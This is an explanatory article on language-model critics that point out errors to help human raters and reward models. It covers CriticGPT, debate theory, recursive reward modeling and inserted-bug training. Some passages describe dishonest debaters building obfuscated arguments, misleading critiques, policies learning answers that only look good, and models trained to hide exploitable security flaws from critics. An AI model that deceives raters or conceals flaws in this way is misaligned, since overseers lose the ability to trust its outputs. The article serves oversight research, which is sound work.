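# Language model critics that point out specific errors for human raters and for reward learning

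## What an error-finding critic does, and the terms needed to judge one

An error-finding critic is a language model that reads a task and another model's answer to it, and points out specific errors in the answer. For example, it might identify the line of a computer program that contains a bug, or the sentence in a summary that contradicts the source. Its output, called a critique, consists of one or more comments, each usually tied to a quoted part of the answer. Developers want critics because they train their language models on human judgements of quality, and human judges miss errors.

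### How models learn from ratings

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, raters, the people who judge model outputs, compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, the instruction-following model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained in this last step is called the policy. Below, "policy" also means any model whose outputs a critic reviews.

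The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual form, called Bradley–Terry, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a 50% chance that the rater prefers A, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

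This procedure doesn't check whether the raters were right. If they regularly prefer a confident answer with a hidden bug, the reward model learns to score such answers highly and the policy learns to write them. The danger grows as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it becomes more accurate, which makes the raters' comparisons much harder.

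Even a correct rating gives little information about a long answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, point out that ordinary RLHF gives the whole reward at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their example is a two-sentence answer about boiling water at high altitude. The first sentence claims that water takes longer to boil there, which the example treats as false, and the second correctly states that it boils at a lower temperature. A single score of −0.35 for the whole answer doesn't show which sentence is wrong, but separate factual accuracy scores of −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second do. Researchers call a reward given at many tokens, sentences or steps a dense reward. A person or a model has to find the errors before a developer can give one.

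### One critique in full

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, print several complete critiques by CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4 and trained largely on code into which contractors had inserted bugs. One of them concerns a small security exercise. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory named `/safedir`. GPT-4 wrote the answer. Its program converts the path to absolute form and then applies this test:

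```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
```

The program refuses access if the path does not begin with `/safedir`. This stops the most obvious attack, a request for `/safedir/../secrets.txt`, because the path becomes `/secrets.txt` on conversion. But `startswith()` only compares characters, so the program opens a file at `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, whose path begins with the same eight characters as the permitted directory. The program also accepts a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) inside `/safedir`, wherever the link leads.

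CriticGPT made three comments on the program and closed with a general remark that the issues must be fixed.

| Code under comment | What the comment claims | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| The `startswith()` test | Symbolic links and similarly named directories can defeat the test; `os.path.commonpath()` or a sturdier method would be better | A real and serious flaw |
| The line that opens the file in read mode | Some users may need to write; opening files without a specific mode could create vulnerabilities | Overstated: the task never mentions writing, and the line does specify a mode |
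| The line that prints unexpected errors | The message could expose sensitive details, and catching every kind of error could bring security risks | A fair point at most, with the severity exaggerated |

McAleese and colleagues note that the critique identifies a vulnerability but overstates the other issues. Even the good comment, about `startswith()`, recommends only a partial fix. `commonpath()` would stop `/safedir_old`, but it also checks only path names, so a symbolic link would still get through unless the program resolved it first. The company's public announcement reproduces the `startswith()` comment and omits the other two, which makes the critic look more precise than it does in the full output. A rater who receives the full critique has to work out which of three comments, all stated with equal confidence, deserves attention.

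### Helping a rater, or replacing one

A developer can show such a critique to a rater, who reads it alongside the answer before giving a judgement. The developer hopes the rater can confirm the flaw in the `startswith()` test in a minute or two, even if the rater would never have found it alone. In the experiments by McAleese and colleagues, contractors who wrote code reviews received the critic's comments as a first draft and often deleted some of them.

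Software can also turn the critic's findings into training labels or rewards without a person involved. In *BALTO* (2026), a method for reducing false claims, a language model extracts the claims in an answer, checks them and returns the wrong stretches of text. A program then matches each stretch to the tokens that the policy produced, so that training can target those tokens.

A false comment from the critic has different effects in the two uses. A human rater may reject it, or may believe it and mark down a good answer. Accepting a critic's verdict when it is wrong is called over-reliance. In an automatic pipeline, a false comment directly penalizes correct text unless something else checks it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) added such a check to a system for mathematical proofs. This check, which they named meta-verification, judges whether the errors in a critique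 exist and whether they justify its verdict.

### Discriminators, reward models and the other "critic"

Several other models in a training system also judge answers, and the literature does not use their names consistently. The easiest way to distinguish them is by what they output.

| Model | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | A task and an answer | Text that names errors, usually with their place |
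| Discriminator | A task and an answer | Flawed or not flawed, often as a probability |
| Reward model | A task and an answer | One score for the whole answer |
| Process reward model | A task and reasoning in steps | A score for each step |
| Value function | A task and an answer so far | The reward still to be expected |

A discriminator can judge an answer correctly without telling a rater why. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained the same model to judge whether an answer contains flaws, which they called "critiqueability", and to describe a flaw, which they called "critique". Critics can also find flaws that discriminators miss. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. On the tenth of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, their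 critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

The line between critic and reward model is less firm, because one model can do both jobs. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, uses "generative reward model" for a model that writes a critique as its reward signal, unlike a scalar reward model, which returns only a number. Other models perform only error localization, which means they identify where an error is but would give a rater no explanation of it. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ask a model which step of a solution contains the first error, and the model outputs a probability for each step and for "none".

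The value function causes the most confusion, since reinforcement learning researchers called it a "critic" long before language models wrote critiques. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that in actor–critic methods, the critic estimates the reward that the policy can expect from its current position. The algorithm compares the actual reward with this estimate and strengthens the choices that did better than expected. Lambert matches a reward model to the question "How good is this whole answer?" and a value function to "How much reward remains from here?", and neither model identifies specific errors. The popular training algorithm GRPO has no value function and uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline. Shao and colleagues used GRPO, so their system has a model that lists errors in proofs but no "critic" in the older sense.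 From here on, "critic" always means the model that names errors.

### Counting real errors and false alarms

Suppose an answer contains 3 real errors. A critic reports 5 errors, and 2 of the 5 are real. Two fractions describe how well it did:

- Precision is the share of reported errors that are real: 2/5 = 0.40.
- Recall is the share of real errors that the critic found: 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

A rater who trusted this critic completely would learn of two errors, miss one and believe in three that do not exist. A comment that reports a nonexistent error, as three of these do, is a hallucinated critique. A nitpick is a true comment about something too small to matter, such as the name of a variable. McAleese and colleagues asked about the two separately on their rating form, which used the term "fake problem" for a hallucinated bug.

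A critic can usually increase recall at the expense of precision. If the critic in the example reported five more errors and one of them was the remaining real error, recall would rise to 1.00 and precision would drop to 3/10 = 0.30. McAleese and colleagues saw this pattern throughout their project, where critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and they did not know which balance would be best for training. A single prompt can give conflicting instructions about this balance. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) has a critic review wrong solutions to reasoning problems. Its prompt tells the critic that coverage matters more than precision and that it should list every plausible location of the first mistake, but ends by telling it to report only errors it is certain of.

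The counts in these fractions depend on choices that differ between studies, such as what counts as a separate error. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a judge model to label each reported error as a new mistake, a consequence of an earlier mistake, a restatement of an earlier wrong result, or no error, and counts the first three as real. If the critic's two hits in the example were a wrong step and the wrong line that followed from it, precision would still be 0.40 under this rule, but it would be 0.20 if only independent mistakes counted.

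Precision also depends on what counts as "real". *The Critique of Critique* (2024) splits a critique into single claims and defines precision as the share that are factual. The scoring prompt in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses the share of the model's points that match points in human critiques. Under that rule, a critic loses precision for finding a genuine error that every human missed.

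Recall is hard to measure because, outside an invented example, nobody knows how many real errors an output contains. Researchers can deliberately add an error to an output, called an inserted error, so that they know its place and nature. Or they can ask expert annotators, trained people who mark errors without a critic's help, to find natural errors, which the policy made by itself. Both methods can miss errors. Annotators can mark only the errors they notice, and if someone inserts one bug into a program that already had two unnoticed ones, a critic that finds only the inserted bug appears to have perfect recall when its true recall is a third.

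An error span is the stretch of text that an annotator or critic marks as wrong. People rarely agree on where a span begins and ends. When Wu and colleagues had two workers mark the same 300 examples, exact agreement on the boundaries was low, but the workers agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a false claim. Wu and colleagues therefore assigned their factuality reward by the sentence. Similarly, *BALTO* marks the entire claim when its software cannot isolate the faulty part. Some errors are spread across many parts of an answer, and OpenAI lists these among the problems that CriticGPT left open.

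### From supervised critics to reward sources

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained critics of short summaries by supervised learning, which means the models learned to imitate critiques written by people. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The critic had to produce a critique even for a perfect answer, so they used separate scores to decide whether to ask for a critique and whether to keep it.

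By 2024, McAleese and colleagues had moved from training critics by imitation to training them on human preferences. They had contractors compare critiques, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward. The critic was still meant to help a person judge.

In 2025 Shao and colleagues used a critic as the source of reward for training a model that writes proofs. Their verifier lists the problems in a proof, then gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, which is used as a reward. Wu and colleagues had turned located errors into rewards in 2023, but their reward models learned from errors that people had marked. Work from 2026 such as *BALTO* uses a language model to mark the errors.

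Large developers have moved in a similar direction, but it is hard to tell how far. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model for tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and cautions that companies often document such practices only partly. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as systems that learn from written or comparative judgements. A judge can rank whole answers without pointing out any errors, so these reports are weak evidence that error-finding critics are widely used.

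### How researchers test critics

The best test of a critic would be to train one policy on ratings from people who have the critic and another on ratings from people who don't, then compare the policies. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but say it was too expensive, so they assumed that ratings from people who catch more bugs produce better policies. They acknowledged that a critic might introduce consistent biases of its own.

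Most research tests one link in that chain. Theoretical work tries to explain why checking a pointed-out error should be easier than finding it. Training experiments vary what a critic learns from, such as inserted errors or expert scores. In controlled experiments, only some raters see critiques, so a difference in what they find can be attributed to the critic. The same design can measure the harm from false comments. Comparisons with expert annotators test whether a critic marks the right places, but not whether the marks help anyone. Reinforcement learning experiments test whether rewards for located errors improve the policy more than a single score would. Scaling studies repeat such measurements with larger models to see whether critics keep up with the outputs they review. Observations of critics in everyday use come closest to real working conditions, but usually lack a comparison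 group.

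## Theoretical arguments: why a pointed-out error should be easier to check

The theoretical case for critics rests on a difference in effort. A rater who reviews a 300-line program alone has to search it for bugs, and never knows whether the search is complete. A rater who reads that line 212 divides by zero when the list is empty has one line and one case to check. Premise by premise, the argument runs:

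1. Finding an error takes a search, and raters miss errors because they search too little or lack the knowledge.
2. The critic finds the serious errors in the policy's outputs.
3. The critic can say what each error is and where it is.
4. A rater can check a named error cheaply and correctly.

If all four premises hold, a rater with a critic can judge outputs that they could not judge alone. Saunders and colleagues treat the last premise, that judging the assistance is simpler than judging the original task, as a key assumption.

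### The analogy with complexity theory

The argument borrows from computational complexity theory, which compares the effort of solving a problem with the effort of checking a solution. One of the test tasks in Saunders and colleagues shows the difference. The model receives a logical formula made of many clauses, such as "not g, or f, or a", and has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 30 variables there are about a billion combinations, but checking a proposed one takes only one pass through the clauses. Checking a critique takes even less work. In their example, the critique names the clause above. The answer sets g to true and both f and a to false, so looking up those three values is enough to show that the clause fails.

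*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranges such tasks in a hierarchy. It replaces the human judge with H, a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Below, q is the question, x is an answer and y is a critique.

| What the judge does | Formula | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | H(q) | P |
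| Judges an answer | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP |
| Judges an answer in light of a critique | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Judges a long exchange of points and counterpoints | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The third formula means that there is an answer x that the judge accepts whatever critique y anyone offers. Proving an answer good therefore requires ruling out every possible critique, while a single valid critique is enough to prove it bad. A rater who accepts an answer because the critic found nothing is trusting that the critic would have found a valid critique if one existed.

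PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues use an example about prime numbers to show how a weak judge could decide such problems. Suppose one model states the number of primes below a million, which the judge cannot recount. The model must also state the count for each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. A second model points to a half with a wrong count, the first model splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge checks a few additions and tests that number.

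Later theoretical work examines how much of a debate a judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that the judge needs to inspect only a logarithmic number of bits. If a circuit with s gates can answer the question, the bound is log(s) + 3, or about 23 bits for a million gates. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the judge checks a constant number of steps however long the argument is, provided that people could verify the whole argument given extensive reflection. Both results assume two competing models, whereas a rater with a critic usually has only one.

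It is uncertain how far these complexity arguments apply to people reading code or prose. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, cite the common belief that P and NP differ to support their assumption that, on many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing good behavior. That belief concerns the hardest cases of formally defined problems, with a judge that never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues themselves call the complexity arguments "analogies only". Leike and colleagues also name yes-or-no questions as an exception, because judging whether "yes" is right can be as hard as answering the question. They expect evaluation to be easier again once the model must explain its answer, because the judge can check the explanation.

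### Critics of critics

A critique can be wrong or incomplete. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a judge choosing between holidays in Alaska and Bali prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. One debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which would rule Bali out. The other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, so Bali is possible again. A judge who stopped after the first objection would have wrongly chosen Alaska.

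Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, which repeats the assistance step to handle tasks that people cannot evaluate directly. The user first trains a model A₁ from unaided judgements on a task that people can evaluate. At each later step k, the model A₍ₖ₋₁₎ helps the user evaluate the outputs of a new model Aₖ. The helper might summarize a long text, solve a smaller problem or point out errors. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, the user would rely on helpers for the narrower jobs of summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and assessing how the characters develop.

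To apply the procedure to critics, the developer trains a first critic on raters' judgments of critiques. The raters then use this critic to judge the policy's answers. If its critiques become too hard to judge, the developer trains a second critic to point out errors in them. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT as only the first step, and do not know when a further step would be worthwhile or whether it would work. In DeepSeekMath-V2, a trained model does the second-level check, which is called meta-verification.

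Leike and colleagues say that for the procedure to scale, each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it supports, and the breakdown into helper tasks must be exhaustive. Otherwise, the new model might optimize any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest that one model could propose a breakdown and another could criticize it for omissions. Whether small mistakes by early helpers grow into larger ones later is an open question. If developers could limit how much these mistakes grow, and if reward modeling worked at each step, an argument like mathematical induction would show that the whole chain works.

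In recursive reward modeling, the rater judges the answer with help from a critique. In the simplest two-step debate, the rater no longer judges the answer, which counts as good if and only if the critique of it fails. Saunders and colleagues tested an automated version on pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries. They sampled several critiques of each summary and gave each critique a helpfulness score, which is a model's estimate that the critique is valid and useful. The highest score served as the measure of how bad the summary was. Accuracy improved with more critiques but seemed to level off below that of the model's direct judgement of whether the summary had flaws. The helpfulness score may have favored nitpicks over severe errors, so the result is stronger evidence against this implementation than against two-step debate in general.

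### The generator, discriminator and critique gaps

The second and third premises, that the critic finds errors and can state them, are easy to confuse when a critic fails. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to separate them by comparing three quantities on one scale:

- G (generator) is the average quality of one answer sampled from the model.
- D (discriminator) is the average quality when the model samples N answers and the discriminator picks the one least likely to contain flaws.
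- C (critique) is the average quality when the model samples N answers and writes a critique of each, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the procedure picks the answer with the least severe valid critique. An invalid critique counts as least severe.

The main results use two answers (N = 2). Quality can be measured as a score from 1 to 7, the share of answers without flaws, or a win rate against the model's ordinary answers. On the win-rate scale, G is 0.5 by definition, and neither D nor C can exceed 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.75 when N = 2.

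Suppose the model writes two summaries that deserve scores of 4 and 6. G is 5. The discriminator prefers the better summary, so D is 6. The critic makes an invalid complaint about the worse summary and a valid but minor one about the better, so the procedure picks the worse summary and C is 4. Averages over many such pairs give the gaps:

| Gap | Calculation | In the example | Meaning of a positive gap |
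|---|---|---|---|
| GD | D − G | +1 | The model can tell its better answers from its worse ones |
| GC | C − G | −1 | Critiques, once a person has checked them, help select better answers |
| CD | D − C | +2 | The model's yes-or-no judgement carries information that its critiques do not |

The CD gap is the important one for oversight. The same model performs all three tasks, so a difference in general ability cannot explain why it does better at one than another. If its yes-or-no judgements select better answers than its critiques do, it detects problems that it does not state in a form a person can confirm. The measured gap was positive on summaries. If it were closed, the model could explain to people why each answer it recognizes as poor is poor.

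A negative GC gap would also cause trouble. Saunders and colleagues imagine a model that can write good answers but cannot always explain what is wrong with worse ones. Raters who depend on its critiques would have no reason to penalize the worse answers, and training could favor answers that merely look good. Saunders and colleagues compare this to someone who can smile well for a photograph but cannot say why another smile looks false. Story plots are the opposite case, since criticizing a poor one is easier than writing a good one.

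The sign of the CD gap does not show conclusively whether a model has knowledge of flaws that its critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might recognize a contributor's writing style and predict that this person's answers tend to be worse. That would enlarge the gap even though the model has no specific error to report. C also benefits from a human check that D lacks. A critic can make doubtful complaints and let the person discard the false ones, so the gap can be zero or negative even if some knowledge stays unstated. McAleese and colleagues concluded that discriminator training was not enough to extract a model's knowledge, because their critics caught so many bugs that the discriminator had confidently missed.

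Critics may even outperform discriminators where human labels are poor. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. A discriminator trained on human labels would learn to accept code that contains it. But if a critic described the vulnerability, a programmer could still recognize the problem.

### Errors that are hard to find, locate or explain

The premise that the critic finds the serious errors failed in one test by McAleese and colleagues. They paired correct and incorrect solutions to difficult programming contest problems and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Comments from an early critic did not significantly help the contractors. McAleese and colleagues suspect a mismatch in computing effort, because they sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique per solution. A policy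 that benefits from a large search can make errors that a critic using little computation will miss.

The premise that a critic can say where each error is holds less well when errors are spread across many parts of an answer, a problem the work on CriticGPT left open. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a more worrying version, the obfuscated argument, which a dishonest debater constructs so that an opponent can only guess which claim is false. The opponent may have good reason to reject the conclusion but still be unable to show the judge which claim is wrong.

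Some judgements are also hard to put into words. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photograph shows a cat and not a dog. Saunders and colleagues say that their approach does not address outputs that a model can recognize as problematic but cannot explain, and that such cases may be a core difficulty of alignment. More training in writing critiques might not enable a model to explain these problems.

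A misleading critique of a good answer can look just like a sound critique of a bad one. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In a debate the other side can rebut a misleading critique, but a rater with a single critic has to come up with the rebuttal. Irving and Amanda Askell later argued, in work that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites, that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

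Finally, checking the critique can be as hard as checking the output. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. A critique of the plan may raise complex economic questions, and answering them may require predicting the effects of climate change.

### How well people judge critiques

In the summarization data of Saunders and colleagues, raters agreed with each other about 75% of the time, both when comparing critiques and when comparing answers. If critiques were easier to judge than answers, we might expect raters to agree about them more often. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug. That description, which raters don't have in ordinary work, makes it easy to see whether a critique names the bug.

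Agreement can be far lower in specialist fields. In *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), a study of criticisms in peer reviews of scientific papers, annotators agreed fairly well on whether a criticism concerned novelty (77.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on whether they accepted the criticism (18.2). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that rating one critique takes 5 to 15 minutes on average, even when both the critique and the position it attacks are short. Experts can disagree even in formal subjects. A table in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists a 2013 study by Inglis and colleagues in which 109 mathematicians split on whether a single proof was valid, although they judged the whole proof, not a named error in it.

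In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether criticizing a critique is easier than writing one. They gave 32 people with bachelor's degrees five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. In the first stage, participants answered each question. In the second, they read two other people's answers with full reasoning, wrote a critique comparing them and chose a final answer. In the third, they also read two such critiques, assessed them and chose again. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct. Its last column gives the result of a majority vote among critiques that took about as much total effort as the third stage.

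| Questions | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and on four of the five sets participants needed less time to assess critiques than to write them. But most of the third stage's advantage disappears when effort is equal. It beats the vote among critiques by 0 to 4 percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. The design also differs from a rater's job because participants at the later stages saw more worked reasoning and had to choose an answer. Their scores therefore do not measure how well they could tell whether one named error was real.

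Wen and colleagues then replaced the human answers and critiques with text from two Qwen2.5 models, using mathematics and English questions on which the models outscored the participants working alone. This is closer to the situation critics are meant for. Reading the models' answers helped a great deal. With the larger model, accuracy on the English questions rose from 34.4% to 67.2%, but adding that model's critiques lowered it to 64.1%, slightly below the 65.6% that the model's own critiques achieved. In the other three combinations of model and subject, critiques raised accuracy by 1.6 to 7.8 points, but a further level of model-written critiques then lowered it.

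## Training experiments with deliberately inserted errors

Training a critic on raters' preferences requires raters who can recognize a good critique, but raters often disagree about which critiques are good. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by having people insert bugs into code before the critic reviewed it, so that raters comparing critiques knew of at least one bug a good critique should mention.

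### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The programs came from the data that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which at least half of the lines were Python and took the largest block of code from each. The answers were short, averaging roughly 300 to 400 tokens. The training then had five steps:

1. A contractor edits the program to introduce subtle bugs and writes a description of each one, worded as if they had caught it in a code review.
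2. The contractor runs a current critic on the edited program and checks that it misses each bug in at least one of three samples.
3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the edited program. Three come from models, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scores each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught each inserted bug, whether it invented any problems and how good it is overall.
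4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The finished system also uses a search at the end to control how long the critique is.

The check in step 2 is a mild filter that removes easy bugs but keeps many that the critic sometimes finds. If a critic catches a bug with probability p on each try, it misses the bug at least once in three tries with probability 1 − p³. A bug that it catches half the time therefore passes the check about 88% of the time, and one that it catches 95% of the time passes only about 14% of the time. Keeping bugs that the critic sometimes finds is useful because a ranking teaches little about a bug if every critique misses it. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule, but they report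 that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find. They updated the critic used in this check twice, so much of the data targets the weaknesses of ChatGPT and much of it targets those of an early CriticGPT.

Contractors usually scored their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did, but they occasionally marked a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive than their own.

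### Why a known bug helps

Critiques of unaltered programs are hard to compare. A contractor may not be able to confirm an obscure claim about a Python library, overlook a serious problem that every critique missed, or prefer the better-written critique to the more accurate one. Many of these programs also contain no serious error, so critiques of them are less useful for training.

Contractors can compare critiques more easily when they have a description of the bug. On the rating form used by McAleese and colleagues, contractors agreed more often about whether a critique caught a specified bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. The reward model learns from the overall rankings, so the description helps indirectly: contractors can consistently rank critiques that catch the bug above those that don't.

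To test whether the inserted bugs mattered, McAleese and colleagues trained other critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse, both on inserted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. This is the most direct evidence for the method, but GPT-4 did the scoring, by imitating the human evaluation, and the paper gives no human ratings of these critics. It is also unclear why they did worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors' disagreements produced a worse reward model, but another possible reason is that the critics' training included fewer programs with serious bugs.

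A second comparison controlled for the amount of training. The production version of ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, so McAleese and colleagues trained another version on a subset of ChatGPT's usual data, with a setup closer to CriticGPT's. Even without the final search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on natural bugs. The result shows that critique data produce a better code critic than general assistant data do, but not how much of the advantage comes from inserting bugs.

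### What the critic learned to leave out

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on held-out inserted bugs and on natural bugs taken from ChatGPT answers where a rater had given a low score and described a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average. They were also harder to spot, since human-written critiques were less often comprehensive for programs containing them.

The natural bugs in the test may be easier to find than natural bugs in general, because someone had already caught each of them. Both sets leave out the bugs that ChatGPT made and nobody noticed, which are the ones raters most need help with.

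Training on inserted bugs also changed what the critic reported. CriticGPT without the search did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to omit many types of error that contractors had rarely inserted. On natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, though the researchers attribute this to its greater caution and smaller training budget. The omissions make sense given the reward, because a critic is seldom rewarded for mentioning a kind of error that contractors seldom insert, and an extra comment makes the critique longer and riskier.

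Inserted errors are very good for measuring a critic's recall on known errors, but its recall on a policy's own errors can be very different. Suppose a critic catches 80% of logic errors and 20% of misunderstandings of the task. If 90% of the inserted errors are logic errors and the rest are misunderstandings, its measured recall is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. If only 30% of the policy's own errors are logic errors and the rest are misunderstandings, its recall on the policy's errors is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. To correct for the difference, a researcher would need to know the proportion of each error type among the policy's own errors, and inserted and natural errors of the same type would have to be equally hard to find.

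### Language models that write the errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, because the results might be closer to an assistant's usual output. Researchers working on prose had already prompted language models to write errors, but had not trained them to do so.

In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) built a critic called FAVA that marks false claims and suggests corrections. They had ChatGPT rewrite Wikipedia passages in styles such as a blog article or a tweet, and then had ChatGPT or GPT-4 insert six types of error, one type at a time. The errors include wrong dates, invented events and claims that no source can confirm. This produced 35,074 training examples for about $3,000, and the Wikipedia-based passages had 3.1 inserted errors on average. The six types were almost equally common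 in the training data, but when students marked errors in real answers by ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, 48% were wrong names, dates and similar details.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, trained a critic mainly for machine translation. They gave GPT-4 a correct sentence and specified the number, type and severity of the errors to insert. GPT-4 wrote a faulty version and explained where each error was and why it was wrong. Inserted errors differ from natural ones, so Xu and colleagues expected this critic to make mistakes on real translations and added a second round of training. The critic wrote several reports on each real output, GPT-4 checked them for faults such as quoting a phrase that did not appear in the text, and they trained the critic on the best report. This second round raised human scores of the reports by 13.7%. The critic needs a correct reference translation,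 which a rater judging a new answer usually doesn't have.

Several later projects use more elaborate lists of errors and more checks. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims into peer reviews of scientific papers. They built a hierarchy of 265 error concepts and matched errors to suitable sentences, so that a wrong number, for example, would go into a sentence about results rather than writing style. A model then discarded any edited sentence that still meant the same as the original. This check doesn't compare the new sentence with the paper, so a few of the inserted "errors" could be true.

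*FormalRx* (2026) works with mathematical statements translated into a formal language that a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4 produced about 70,000 faulty translations and recorded the location and nature of each error. About 56,000 of these compiled, and 52,521 also passed a second model's check of the error label. A single model may tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake, so *FRED* (2025) used three models to insert errors into financial text.

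### Training a model to fool the critic

Contractors in the CriticGPT project looked for bugs that the current critic missed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, automated this process for mathematical reasoning. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One, the "sneaky generator", turns a correct solution step into a faulty one, and the other is the critic. The critic wins if it detects the fault, and the generator wins if the critic accepts a step that is really faulty. The winner receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1.

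To check whether an altered step in the game was really faulty, Chen and colleagues had another model finish the solution many times from both the original step and the altered one. They kept the pair only if the model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This test needs no human labels, but it excludes real errors that the model sometimes corrects, and it could admit a correct step that leads to a dead end. Before any reinforcement learning, 21.5% of the generator's altered steps passed the test. The share was 33.6% for the final generator, but only 12.1% for one trained without a penalty for harmless changes.

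The generator and critic also have to be fairly evenly matched. After one round, the critic judged 76.8% of steps correctly on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with faulty steps labelled by people. The new generator fooled this critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on the resulting data reduced the critic's accuracy to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues then paired the new generator with the original critic. It fooled that critic 32.5% of the time, and training on those data raised accuracy to 77.7%.

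For code, a program can check whether an inserted flaw is real. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained attacker models to hide security weaknesses in changes to real applications and defender models to find them. An attacker is rewarded only if its change builds, passes the tests, completes the assigned programming task and allows a working exploit. The path the exploit takes through the code also shows where the weakness is, so nobody has to mark it by hand. The attackers also write harmless changes, so a defender can't succeed just by recognizing model-written code.

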